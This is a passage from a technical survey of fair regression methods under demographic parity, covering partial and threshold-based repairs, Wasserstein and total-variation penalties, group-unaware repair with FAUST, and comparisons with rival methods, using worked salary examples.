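| 0.50 | 71% | 1.13 | 8.6% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 3.30 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10.69 | 81% |
| 0 | 0% | 13.20 | 100% |

Chzhen and Schreuder highlight the case $\alpha=0.5$, which halves unfairness for about 8.5 per cent of the increase in error that closing the gap completely would cause. Their unfairness measure is a squared quantity, however, so the groups are still 71 per cent as far apart as before. Halving the actual gap adds a quarter of the full increase in error. Early reductions in the gap do add less error than later ones, with the first tenth accounting for 1 per cent of the full increase and the last tenth for 19 per cent.

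Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, recommend the same blend, also known as geometric repair, for phasing in a change. An employer could close the gap in three equal yearly steps, with added errors of 1.5, 5.9 and 13.2. As with the full repair, the population's average prediction stays the same at every step. Blending the base predictor with any fair rule other than the barycenter reduces that rule's added error by the same quadratic factor, though the error is larger to begin with.

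With little data, relaxing parity may barely improve accuracy. For a linear model with a separate constant for each group, Chzhen and Schreuder show that the best achievable error is, up to constants and a term for the confidence level, the larger of two quantities. The first is the error added by the repair, $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ times the original unfairness. The second is the estimation error $\sigma^2(p+K)/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $p$ the number of features, $K$ the number of groups and $n$ the sample size. With a noise variance of 50, 20 features and two groups, the estimation error is 11 for 100 people and 0.11 for 10,000. In the small sample it already exceeds the 3.3 that half a repair adds, so an even weaker repair would barely improve accuracy.

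### Limits on the Wasserstein distance

Chzhen and Schreuder's limit is relative to the original unfairness. Wang and colleagues instead set an absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups, and for two groups under squared loss they derive exact formulas. As in the full repair, the best rule keeps the weighted average of the two quantile functions, $\bar Q(u)$. Only the gap $\Delta(u)$ between them changes, and the adjusted quantile functions are

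$$Q_A=\bar Q-p_B\Delta,\qquad Q_B=\bar Q+p_A\Delta.$$

Among the new gaps that satisfy the tolerance, the best is the one with the smallest average squared difference from the original gap $\Delta^*$. Its form depends on which distance is used.

- **Wasserstein-2** limits the root-mean-square gap. If the original distance $D$ exceeds the tolerance, the rule multiplies every gap by $\varepsilon/D$.
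- **Wasserstein-1** limits the average absolute gap. The rule subtracts the same threshold from the size of every gap and sets gaps smaller than the threshold to zero.
- **Wasserstein-infinity** limits the largest gap at any rank. The rule clips gaps above $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and leaves the others unchanged.

The next table applies each rule to the running example. The tolerances are 4.2 for Wasserstein-2, which is half the original distance, and 4 for the other two.

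| Within-group rank | Original gap | Wasserstein-2 | Wasserstein-1 | Wasserstein-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average gap | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Added error | 0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

All three rules leave an average gap of 4. The Wasserstein-1 rule has the lowest transport cost, but it leaves a gap of 8 at the rank where the groups differed most and removes the gap where they were already close. Clipping has a 40 per cent higher transport cost, but it guarantees that predictions for two people at the same rank differ by no more than 4. An employer who has to explain the result to staff would probably find that guarantee easiest to defend.

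The KS distance stays at 0.4 under all three rules. Before and after each repair, three-fifths of group A and one-fifth of group B have predictions of 33 or less. Chzhen and Schreuder bound a KS measure of unfairness, but their bound depends on the fourth root of the squared unfairness. Halving every gap therefore lowers the bound by only 29 per cent, even if the density of the predictions stays the same. An organisation whose auditor uses the KS distance should not rely on a tolerance set in Wasserstein terms.

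The rules also preserve the order of predictions within each group. When the original gap grows from one rank to the next, the new gap grows by at most as much, which is enough to keep both adjusted quantile functions nondecreasing.

With three or more groups, the Wasserstein-infinity problem remains fairly simple. At each rank, the solver finds the interval of width $\varepsilon$ that gives the least loss when any group's prediction outside it is moved to the nearest end. If a group's results are no longer in rank order, sorting them restores it. The other two distances need an iterative algorithm.

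The groups need not move by the same amount. In the simulation with constants of 1, 3 and 5, a tolerance of half the largest gap requires the outer groups to come within 2 of each other. The two-group formula predicts that the lowest group, which is also the smallest, should move up by 1.43 and the highest, which is also the largest, should move down by 0.57. The middle group is then close enough to both and does not need to move. Wang and colleagues measured moves of 1.58 and 0.54. Closing only half the gap recovered 74.7 per cent of the accuracy lost to parity, almost exactly the 75 per cent predicted by the quadratic formula.

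### Partial repair of Californian incomes

For their income study, Wang and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model on 40 per cent of the records, used 30 per cent for the repair and tested on the rest. With tolerances just under half the original distance, the Wasserstein-1 and Wasserstein-2 rules each recovered about 61 per cent of the $R^2$ lost to parity. Their accuracy was nearly the same at every other tolerance too. We would expect this similarity from a gap that is almost the same size at most ranks, because shrinking, subtracting and clipping all have the same effect on a constant gap.

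The quadratic formula predicts a recovery of 73 per cent. Part of the shortfall is unrelated to fairness. When the tolerance was 28/29 of the original distance, the repair needed to change the predictions very little, but $R^2$ was still 0.0008 below that of the unadjusted model. Unlike the unadjusted predictions, the repaired ones pass through estimated ranks and a grid of 2,000 points. This step probably explains about a tenth of the apparent loss in $R^2$ from imposing parity.

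A second analysis compared White, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three-quarters of the repair sample, but the largest held-out gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. An analyst who compared each minority only with the majority would have missed it. At a tolerance of zero, the largest held-out gap fell from 0.279 to 0.082 and $R^2$ fell by 0.0099. The fitted curves matched almost perfectly on the repair sample, so the remaining gap appeared only when the repair was applied to new people.

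### Merging some people and leaving others alone

Generali Lince and colleagues use a penalty instead of a limit, minimising the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the gap between two groups. If that measure is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance and the rule can use the group label, the solution is again a blend, which gives the base prediction a weight of $p_Ap_B/(p_Ap_B+\lambda)$. In the running example, $\lambda=0.1875$ halves every gap.

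Their other penalty, total variation, behaves quite differently. The total variation distance is the smallest share of people who have different predictions from their partners when we pair off the two groups. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no values in common. Bringing two predictions closer together doesn't reduce it unless they become equal. For each pair with predictions $a$ and $b$, the best rule therefore either merges them at their weighted average or leaves both unchanged, whichever costs less. The cost of a pair is

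$$\min\bigl(\lambda,\;p_Ap_B(a-b)^2\bigr).$$

The cap makes this cost non-convex in the distance, and sorting no longer gives the best pairs. Suppose $\lambda=15$, so merging is worthwhile up to a gap of about 8.9. The table compares pairing by rank with the optimal pairing. Each row represents a fifth of each group, and each cell gives the prediction in A, the prediction in B and the outcome.

| Paired by rank | Paired optimally |
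|---|---|
| 20 and 28: merge at 26 | 20 and 48: leave alone |
| 24 and 36: leave alone | 24 and 28: merge at 27 |
| 30 and 38: merge at 36 | 30 and 36: merge at 34.5 |
| 36 and 40: merge at 39 | 36 and 38: merge at 37.5 |
| 40 and 48: merge at 46 | 40 and 40: stay at 40 |
| Added error: 7.8 | Added error: 2.1 |

Both versions leave a total variation distance of 0.2, but pairing by rank adds almost four times as much error. It also reverses the order within group A, because one person moves from 20 to 26, past the person who stays at 24. Generali Lince and colleagues correctly use sorted pairs for the Wasserstein penalty and leave the total variation case as a transport problem to solve. But anyone who just adds a cap to the sorting code from a full repair would get the wrong answer.

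Once we know whom to leave out of each group, we can match the rest optimally by sorting, because uncrossing two matched pairs never raises the cost. For two groups of $n$ people each, a dynamic program like those used to align two texts can find both whom to leave out and how to match the rest in about $n^2$ steps, which is slower than sorting but much faster than a general solver.

Generali Lince and colleagues call the Wasserstein penalty egalitarian, because everyone moves a little to reduce a shared inequality. They call total variation sufficientarian, because it produces exact equality for as many people as it can and leaves inequality at the extremes. The second label fits badly, because sufficientarians such as Harry Frankfurt, whom they cite, hold that what matters is everyone having enough. In the example, the total variation rule leaves the lowest-paid fifth of group A at 20 and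 raises the three-fifths above them.

The experiments also give little reason to choose total variation. On law-school and crime data, using rules that did not see the group label, models with the Wasserstein penalty had better trade-offs even when the gap was measured by total variation. In theory the total variation penalty should do better on its own measure, so the cause must lie in the estimation. The last step fits an ordinary regression model to the repaired values. If that model smooths over the jumps between merged and unmerged predictions, it probably breaks many of the exact matches.

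### Parity at chosen thresholds

Charpentier and colleagues equalise the groups only at points that matter for a decision. The user chooses thresholds $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and target shares $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_M$, and the rule must satisfy

$$\mathbb P(g(X,S)\le z_m\mid S=s)=\ell_m$$

for every group and threshold. If $z_m$ is 50,000 and $\ell_m$ is 0.5, every group's median prediction is 50,000. A second version leaves the shares open and requires only that each group's share equal the population's. A third matches the distributions throughout a chosen range.

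The method restricts predictions to a grid of $K$ values. For a person in group $s$, it chooses the grid value $y$ that minimises

$$p_s\bigl(y-f^*(x,s)\bigr)^2+\sum_m\lambda_{s,m}\mathbf 1\{y\le z_m\}.$$

Here $\lambda_{s,m}$ acts as a charge on group $s$ for a prediction at or below $z_m$, or as a reward if it is negative.

Suppose an employer in the running example reserves a senior grade for predictions above 37. One-fifth of group A and three-fifths of group B qualify. Use a grid of whole thousands, and give predictions of 37 or less a penalty of 5 in group A and a reward of 5 in group B. Raising a group A prediction from 36 to 38 adds $0.25\times2^2=1$ to the objective and removes the penalty of 5, so the prediction moves. Raising one from 30 to 38 would add 16, so it stays. In group B, lowering the prediction of 38 to 37 adds 0.75, which is less than the reward, so it moves. Lowering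 40 to 37 would add 6.75, which is more than the reward, so it stays. Two-fifths of each group now qualify, and the added error is 0.35, compared with 13.2 for full parity.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the charges and applies the rule to the repair sample. It raises a group's charge if too many people in that group fall at or below a threshold, and lowers it if too few do. The objective is convex, so standard methods can find the minimum.

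The added error depends a good deal on the target share. If the employer insisted that three-fifths of each group qualify, as in group B originally, the rule would have to raise people in group A from 30 to 38, and the added error would be 3.4. The second version of the method avoids this by finding the common share that adds the least error.

Charges at a threshold also create discontinuities in the adjusted predictions. With the charge of 5, a base prediction of 34 in group A becomes 38, while one of 33 stays at 33, so nobody in group A has an adjusted prediction between 33 and 38. Charpentier and colleagues warn that these jumps could harm decisions that are sensitive to small changes in score.

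Their accuracy and fairness guarantees pull in opposite directions. A finer grid reduces the error from rounding, which is of order $1/K$, but the bound on the expected violation of the fairness targets is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac{K^2}{N}$$

for a repair sample of $N$ people. They suggest $K=N^{1/3}$ as a compromise, or about 22 values for 10,000 people. Their own experiments use 201 values. In the simulations, which had 4,000 people in total, the second term is at least 10 before any constant, so the bound gives no information about a share that can't exceed 1.

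The simulations had two equally likely groups, with outcomes in one group higher by 15 plus a curved term. Charpentier and colleagues repaired a regression tree at the quartiles, over a range and at every grid point. As they added thresholds, the KS distance fell and the predictions moved further from the original model. The crime data showed the same pattern. In the population, this pattern is guaranteed because extra thresholds only add constraints. The experiments do confirm that a few thresholds can remove the disparity at a cut-off while leaving most of the distribution unchanged.

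### Is transport brittle?

Charpentier and colleagues prefer thresholds to optimal transport partly because, they say, transport depends on the choice of cost function and may behave badly with outliers, several clusters of predictions, or groups of unequal size. Their experiments don't test these claims. The simulated groups were the same size, and the crime data had 1,032 communities in one group and 962 in the other. They also computed full parity with their own grid method, putting a threshold at every grid value, so the comparison gives little evidence about the sorting procedure.

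Objections to the choice of cost are weak for regression, because the squared cost comes from the loss that the model already minimises, and the threshold method uses it too. Charpentier and colleagues are right that the barycenter changes with the scale, whereas a condition such as "equal shares above 50,000" means the same thing in dollars and in logarithms. But the predictions that best meet that condition also depend on the scale.

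Outliers do little damage to a full repair because it adjusts each rank separately. Suppose two groups differ by 8 at every rank except in the top 1 per cent, where some absurd predictions in one group make the gap 400. The outliers don't affect how full repair or blending adjusts the lower 99 per cent, but part of the error carries over to the other group's top 1 per cent.

With an absolute tolerance, outliers can distort the correction of ordinary gaps much more. Without the outliers, a tolerance of 4 would reduce every gap to 4 under all three Wasserstein rules. With them, the Wasserstein-2 distance is about 41, so the Wasserstein-2 rule multiplies every gap by about 0.1 and ordinary gaps fall to 0.8. The Wasserstein-1 rule cuts them to 0.08, because the top 1 per cent uses up nearly the whole tolerance. Only clipping still leaves ordinary gaps at 4. Average-based tolerances are therefore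 brittle, and an organisation should check the gap at each rank before using one.

Hu and colleagues corrupted the training outcomes of a model of Texan log wages and then applied the standard barycenter repair. The mean squared error rose from 0.55 with clean data to 1.87 with half the outcomes corrupted and 5.70 with three-quarters corrupted. Forcing the repaired predictions into a distribution shape estimated from Californian data lowered the last figure to 4.76. Most of the added error remained, so it probably came from the base predictor. They don't report errors for the unrepaired model, which would show whether it did.

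Clusters are a more serious problem. Suppose group A has half its predictions at 30 and half at 60, while group B has 40 per cent at 30 and 60 per cent at 60. Between ranks 0.4 and 0.5, the repair averages 30 and 60, weighted by the usual group shares, and gets 52.5. A tenth of each group gets a prediction that the base model never makes, and a small error in rank can move someone by many thousands. Thresholds don't avoid this, because equalising the shares below 45 would mean moving some people from one cluster to just beyond 45, where the base model also makes no predictions.

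Both methods are less reliable for small groups, because they estimate shares from each group's own repair sample. The threshold method has an advantage when there are only a few thresholds, because the typical sampling error in the difference between two groups' shares at one fixed threshold is less than half the typical largest error over all thresholds. With a few hundred people in the smaller group, parity may be achievable at one threshold but not at all of them.

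### Setting and reporting a tolerance

A relative tolerance suits a transition, since a target like "close half the gap this year" can be set without knowing the units. Chzhen and Schreuder prefer relative limits because they find $\alpha$ easier to interpret than a bound on the KS or total variation distance. An absolute limit of 4,000 on salary gaps is just as easy to interpret, and it means the same thing for every model. With a relative limit, if a retrained model has twice the original gap, closing half of it leaves the groups as far apart as they were before any repair. For a lasting policy, an absolute limit is better, preferably on the largest gap at any rank.

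One can't choose the tolerance using the repair sample, because the fitted curves satisfy any tolerance there by construction. Wang and colleagues advise choosing it on separate validation data. One would fit the repair at, say, ten tolerances from zero to the original gap, then measure the error and every pairwise gap on the validation set. Tightening the tolerance is worthwhile only while the validation gap keeps falling. Once the gap stops falling, a tighter tolerance mostly fits the repair to sampling noise and still reduces accuracy. The published figures should come from a third set of people not used in any of these steps.

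Those figures should include the distance used, the tolerance in the same units, and the gap and error before and after the repair. With several groups, the reported gap should be the largest over all pairs of groups, as the Californian results for Black and Asian adults show. How far each group's predictions moved is also worth stating, especially for the smallest group.

Parity at thresholds needs more disclosure because someone has to choose the thresholds. Charpentier and colleagues recommend publishing them along with the target shares, testing alternatives, and checking subgroups and the tails. In the salary example, the employer can truthfully report equal access to the senior grade with an added error of 0.35. But the KS distance is still 0.4, and predictions for the lowest-paid fifth of group A are 8,000 below those for the lowest-paid fifth of group B.

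## Repairing predictions when the group is unknown

The one-dimensional repair needs the group label to look up a person's rank. In the running example, a base prediction of 36 becomes 39 in group A but 33 in group B, and without the label we can't tell which value applies. Partial repairs also need the label, because they too adjust each group's predictions separately.

### Why guessing the group fails

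The guessing workaround uses a classifier to estimate group membership from the features. A hard guess applies the repair for the more likely group. A soft guess averages the repaired values for both groups, weighted by each group's estimated probability. Suppose someone has a base prediction of 36, which would be repaired to 39 in one group and 33 in the other. If the two groups are equally likely, the soft guess returns 36 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

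Generali Lince and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that hard guesses can fail. In a salary version of it, two groups are equally large, with expected salaries spread evenly from 20 to 60 thousand in group A and from 40 to 60 thousand in group B. The classifier guesses each person's group from their expected salary alone. Everyone below 40 must belong to group A. Above 40, two-thirds of people belong to group B, so the classifier guesses B for everyone there, including half of group A. That half then gets group B's repair, which lowers every prediction that was under 60. Afterwards, half of group B but only a quarter of group A have predictions above 45. The KS distance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, whereas using the true labels would have reduced it to zero.

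Equalising the prediction distributions of the guessed groups doesn't solve the problem either. In a second counterexample, the classifier correctly identifies 80 per cent of group A and all of group B. Once the guessed groups have identical distributions, 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B have predictions in the lower half of the range. Group A's average prediction, which was originally lower than group B's, is now higher.

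The next table shows how much of the original Wasserstein-2 gap each method left on held-out data when the target was full parity. FAUST is the two-dimensional method from the earlier timing comparison. The Adult model predicts age, and its groups are men and women. The other two models predict law-school grades and crime rates, with White and non-White groups.

| Data set | Hard guess | Soft guess | FAUST | True group label |
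|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 110% | 7% | 6% |
| Law School | 37% | 46% | 11% | 11% |
| Communities and Crime | 23% | 27% | 9% | 13% |

On the Adult data, soft guesses left the groups' predictions slightly further apart than no repair. The original gap was small, about 0.024 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the crime data. Guessing worked best on the crime data, probably because the social and economic features reveal a community's largest racial group fairly well. In a simulation, guessing worked as well as using the true labels only when the features revealed the group almost perfectly.

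### Two numbers for each person

Divol and Gaucher characterised the most accurate fair rule that uses the features alone. For two groups, it depends on the features only through two numbers. One is the expected outcome, $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$. The other is the signed group probability,

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(A\mid x)}{p_A}-\frac{\mathbb{P}(B\mid x)}{p_B}=\frac{\mathbb{P}(A\mid x)-p_A}{p_A\,p_B}.$$

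It is positive if a person's features make group A more likely than it is in the whole population, negative if they make group A less likely, and zero if they contain no information about the group.

To see why this number matters, suppose 3 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B share a combination of features. Whatever prediction these people get, 2 per cent of each group cancel out when the groups' distributions are compared. Only the extra 1 per cent of group A can make the distributions differ, and an equal excess of group B with other features must get the same prediction to balance it. Parity therefore only requires the two groups' excesses to have the same distribution of predictions.

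Each person contributes $|\Delta|$ to the excess, so one unit of excess consists of $1/|\Delta|$ people. Moving that unit from the expected outcome $\eta$ to a prediction $y$ costs

$$\frac{(\eta-y)^2}{|\Delta|}.$$

Changing a prediction by a given amount reduces accuracy equally for everyone, but it narrows the gap less when the person's $|\Delta|$ is small.

The repair now matches the excess of group A, where $\Delta$ is positive, with the excess of group B, where it is negative. For a matched pair with expected outcomes $h_1$ and $h_2$ and signed probabilities $d_1$ and $d_2$, the best common prediction and its cost are

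$$y=\frac{|d_2|h_1+|d_1|h_2}{|d_1|+|d_2|},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{(h_1-h_2)^2}{|d_1|+|d_2|}.$$

Divol and Gaucher prove that the matching with the lowest total cost gives the unique best fair rule. For anyone with $\Delta=0$, this rule predicts their expected outcome. The theorem needs a stronger version of the earlier condition on ties, namely that the expected outcome is not a function of $\Delta$ on any set containing a positive share of people. The matching has no formula, because sorting people by expected outcome ignores their different values of $\Delta$.

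### A worked repair

Suppose group A again has 25 per cent of the population. One person has an expected salary of 30 and a 55 per cent chance of belonging to group A, so $\Delta=(0.55-0.25)/0.1875=1.6$. Another has an expected salary of 42 and a 10 per cent chance, so $\Delta=-0.8$. If the repair matches them, both get

$$\frac{0.8\times30+1.6\times42}{2.4}=38.$$

The first person's prediction rises by 8 and the second's falls by 4. Within a pair, each prediction moves in proportion to $|\Delta|$, so it moves further for the person whose features give more information about their group.

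Here is the best repair for an invented population of seven people that includes these two.

| Number of people | Expected salary | Chance of being in group A | $\Delta$ | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 38 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 48 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.10 | −0.8 | 38 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.175 | −0.4 | 48 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.25 | 0 | 42 |

We can check parity by adding up the probabilities. Group A has 1.75 expected members, of whom 0.75 get 38, 0.25 get 42 and 0.75 get 48. Group B's figures are three times as large, so the two distributions are identical. The repair adds 27.4 to the mean squared error, while giving everyone the average adds 49.0.

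Three people have an expected salary of 42, but the repair lowers the prediction to 38 for two of them and leaves the third at 42. They differ only in how likely they are to belong to group A. The two whose predictions change have features more typical of group B, so lowering their predictions helps close the gap between the groups. Lowering the third person's prediction would affect both groups equally.

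In this example, everyone who ends at the same prediction has moved by the same multiple of $\Delta$ (5 for those at 38 and 10 for those at 48). This suggests a simpler method. For each cut-off $y$, it finds the multiple $k$ at which equal shares of both groups satisfy $\eta+k\Delta\ge y$. Each person's prediction is then the highest cut-off they pass. The method works only if nobody passes a higher cut-off after failing a lower one, a condition Divol and Gaucher call nestedness. Nestedness always holds when the features include the group label, but they show how to construct populations in which it fails.

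### Order within groups, and the price of a missing label

A group-aware repair can preserve the order of predictions within each group. Divol and Gaucher prove that a group-unaware repair can't if the base predictor violates parity and everyone's features are compatible with both groups. To preserve the order in both groups, it would have to apply one increasing function to everyone's base prediction, and an increasing function can't make two different distributions equal.

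In the example with salaries from 20 to 60, the best group-unaware rule adds 15 to every prediction below 40 and subtracts 5 from every prediction above it. Both groups end up spread evenly from 35 to 55, so parity holds exactly. But the rule raises a prediction of 39 to 54 and lowers a prediction of 41 to 36. It also lowers the predictions of half of group A, the lower-paid group, by 5. A repair using the true group labels would not have lowered any prediction in group A.

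The group-unaware rule is also less accurate, adding 75 to the mean squared error in this example, compared with 33 for the group-aware rule. On the crime data, Generali Lince and colleagues found that full parity raised the error by 90 per cent without the label and by 64 per cent with it.

If the group label is one of the features, the two-number rule becomes the one-dimensional repair. Each person's chance of being in group A is 1 or 0. With the same group shares, $\Delta$ is therefore 4 for everyone in group A and −4/3 for everyone in group B. The common prediction simplifies to $p_Ah_1+p_Bh_2$, and the cost to $p_Ap_B(h_1-h_2)^2$. Since this cost depends only on the expected outcomes, sorting by them gives the best matching.

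An intermediate case is a group label that is sometimes wrong, such as one recorded by a third party. Generali Lince and colleagues treat such a label as one more feature, which makes $\Delta$ more informative without requiring the label to be correct. A label guessed from the existing features adds nothing, because $\Delta$ already contains that information.

### The FAUST algorithm

FAUST, short for Fairness for Aware and Unaware Settings, estimates the two numbers and solves the matching problem on a sample.

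1. Train a base predictor on the features, and a classifier that estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group.
2. Run both models on the repair sample and calculate $\Delta$ for everyone.
3. Put people with a positive $\Delta$ in one set and people with a negative $\Delta$ in the other. Leave anyone within $10^{-6}$ of zero at their base prediction.
4. Weight each person by $|\Delta|$, and scale the weights to add up to 1 in each set.
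5. Calculate the cost of every pair with one person from each set, and solve the transport problem between the two weighted sets.
6. Calculate the common prediction for each matched pair. If the solution splits a person's weight among several partners, average the results in the same proportions.
7. Train a regression model to predict these targets from the two numbers. For a new person, calculate both numbers and apply this model.

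The weights in step 4 turn a sample of people into a sample of the two excesses. A partial repair changes only the costs and targets in steps 5 and 6. The transport problem gives predictions only for people in the repair sample, so a final model is needed to predict for anyone else. In the main experiments, the base predictor was a linear regression, the classifier was a logistic regression, and the final model was a random forest with 200 trees.

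FAUST doesn't need group labels at prediction time, but it needs them to train the classifier and estimate the group shares. For organisations that have no individual labels, Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, use the distributions of features in each group of a wider population to construct a single map. Their method assumes that the organisation's data are an unbiased sample of that population, which may not be true if the data come from people who chose to apply for a job.

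### What happens when the estimates are wrong

Generali Lince and colleagues added random noise separately to the group probabilities and to the base predictions, while aiming for full parity. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.5, which is large for probabilities between 0 and 1 and outcomes scaled from −1 to 1.

Fairness weakened as noise in the group probabilities increased. The Wasserstein-2 gap grew towards its original size, while the mean squared error stayed about the same. The noise makes the two sets look more alike than they are, so the transport step corrects too little. When noise in the base predictions increased instead, the gap stayed close to zero but the error rose.

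An organisation that uses FAUST therefore depends on its classifier for parity. The group-aware repair needs no classifier, and its fairness bound holds for any base predictor. Independent noise is also a fairly gentle test. A real classifier may underestimate the probability of group A for an entire occupation. The repair would then undercorrect everyone in it, and the error wouldn't average out across people as random noise does.

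The method worked well with small samples. On the crime data, training on 500 communities gave about the same trade-off between error and fairness as training on the full set of 1,587. With little law-school data, pushing towards full parity eventually raised the error without narrowing the gap, but this did not happen with 10,000 students.

### Small gaps can be expensive to close

Without the label, full parity can greatly increase error even if the groups barely differ. Suppose two equally large groups contain only two kinds of people, with expected salaries of 30 and 50. In group A, 51 per cent have the lower expected salary, and in group B, 49 per cent do. Any rule that treats the two kinds differently leaves a gap between the groups. The best fair rule therefore predicts 40 for everyone, which adds 100 to the mean squared error, whereas a group-aware repair that can break ties at random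 adds only 2.

Something similar happened in one of Generali Lince and colleagues' simulations. The outcome was $2X_1-X_2$ plus noise, and only $X_1$ differed between the groups. When that difference was very small, FAUST moved predictions towards the overall average and the error became large. Some of this loss is unavoidable, for the same reason as in the salary example. But a rule that used only $X_2$ would satisfy parity with an error of 4.25, compared with 5.25 for predicting the average. Estimation noise probably explains the rest of the loss, since the scaling in step 4 gives tiny estimates of $\Delta$ as much total weight as large ones.

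If the original gap is already small, allowing a tolerance is far better than requiring full parity. In the two-salary example, the KS distance is only 0.02 before any repair, and accepting it avoids the whole 100.

### Does the rule infer group membership?

The main objection to group-unaware repairs is that they still use the group indirectly. $\Delta$ is a rescaled estimate of the protected attribute, and Divol and Gaucher acknowledge that the best fair rule indirectly implements disparate treatment. They also consider it a problem that the rule may use features irrelevant to the outcome only because those features predict the group.

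Their result explains an earlier finding about classifiers. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring depended only on work experience. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. A classifier trained to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, but not given applicants' sex at prediction time, used hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men whom the ordinary classifier would have rejected.

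Lipton and colleagues also point out that developers have a bad incentive, since they can improve such a model by adding features that predict the group, even if those features have nothing to do with the job. Neural networks can find this information on their own. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, a 2022 paper on fair neural networks, found that networks trained for parity separated people by protected attribute in their last layer, although the attribute was not an input.

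The objection is correct, and a better algorithm can't remove it, because the best fair rule depends on $\Delta$. How much the objection matters depends on why the label is missing. If an employer never collected the label, inferring it may be acceptable, and the realistic alternative may be no repair. If the law forbids using the label, replacing it with an estimate is risky. Lipton and colleagues note that disparate treatment under US employment law includes intentional discrimination through proxy variables, and they argue that a model able to reconstruct the group perfectly should be no less suspect than one that uses it openly. FAUST at least makes the inference visible, since an auditor can inspect each person's $\Delta$ and see how it changed their prediction, which is much harder with a network trained for parity.

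### Two groups and no finite-sample guarantee

Divol and Gaucher's theorem covers only two groups, as does FAUST. More groups are easy to handle when the label is known, and Feng and colleagues call the extension of their own method natural. When the label is unknown, a single signed number isn't enough to describe which of several groups a person probably belongs to, and balancing the groups becomes a transport problem among more than two distributions. Merging groups is a poor substitute, because a repair for White and non-White adults would ignore a gap between Black and Asian adults like the one in California.

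There is also no counterpart yet to Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the KS distance, and Generali Lince and colleagues leave a formal guarantee to future work. They expect the transport step to converge quickly however many features there are, because it always works with two numbers per person. But this assumes that the estimates of both numbers become accurate as the data grow, and estimating them from many features is the harder part. Until there is a guarantee, an organisation can only check parity by measuring it on held-out people whose group it knows.

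## Accuracy and fairness compared with other methods

Among prediction rules that can use the group label and satisfy parity, none has a lower squared error in the population than the barycenter repair. This is a theorem, so if another method scores better on real data, either it doesn't fully satisfy parity, the benchmark uses a different measure, or the method estimates some quantity, such as the expected outcome, more accurately from the sample.

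The running example, with group shares of 0.25 and 0.75, shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Rule | Added error | Squared Wasserstein-2 gap left | Gap in averages left | KS distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barycenter repair | 13.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map A onto B | 17.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B onto A | 52.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift both groups to the same average | 12.0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
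| Partial repair that keeps 30% of each gap | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Mapping group A onto group B adds $1/p_B$ times as much error as the barycenter repair, which is a third more in this example. An employer that refuses to lower anyone's prediction might accept the extra error, because this map raises group A's predictions and leaves group B's unchanged. The average prediction then rises from 36 to 38. Mapping group B, the majority, onto group A adds four times as much error as the barycenter repair. If group A were 1 per cent of the population, mapping it onto group B would add 1 per cent more error than the barycenter repair.

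The shift adds less error than the barycenter repair only because it leaves a gap between the distributions. A partial repair with the same squared gap and KS distance as the shift adds about half as much error as the shift does. But no rule can equalise the two averages while adding less than 12.0 to the error. The shift would therefore do better on a benchmark that measured the gap in averages, and the partial repair would do better on one that measured the squared gap or the KS distance.

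### How the main rivals work

The reductions method of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) changes how the model is trained by turning the fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. The algorithm trains a model, penalizes predictions that break parity, trains again, and finally chooses at random among the trained models.

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) presents FairReg, a post-processing method for the group-unaware setting. The method restricts predictions to a grid of evenly spaced values and gives each person a probability of receiving each value. Parity then requires every group to have the same average probability at each grid value. These constraints and the expected squared error are both linear in the probabilities, so a linear program could find the best rule, but that program becomes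 very large with a fine grid and many groups.

FairReg avoids it with two changes. It adds an entropy term, which makes the solution slightly more random and much smoother, and it solves the dual problem, which looks for a set of charges on the grid values instead of a set of probabilities for every person. For two groups, the probability of prediction $y$ for someone with features $x$ is proportional to

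$$\exp\Bigl(\beta\bigl[c_y\,\Delta(x)-(\eta(x)-y)^2\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $c_y$ combines the charges at $y$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the rule less random. The other two quantities are the expected outcome and the signed group probability, which FAUST also uses. As the grid becomes finer and $\beta$ grows, both methods target the same fair rule but compute it differently.

In the seven-person example from the previous section, the exact fair predictions were 38, 42 and 48. With these values as the grid and charges $c_y$ of −30, 0 and 100, someone with an expected salary of 42 and $\Delta=-0.8$ scores $24-16=8$ at 38, 0 at 42, and $-80-36=-116$ at 48. The highest score is at 38, which is that person's exact fair prediction, and for the other six people the highest score is also at the exact fair prediction. The person gets 38 with a probability of 98 per cent when $\beta=0.5$, but only 69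 per cent when $\beta=0.1$, in which case the prediction is otherwise almost always 42.

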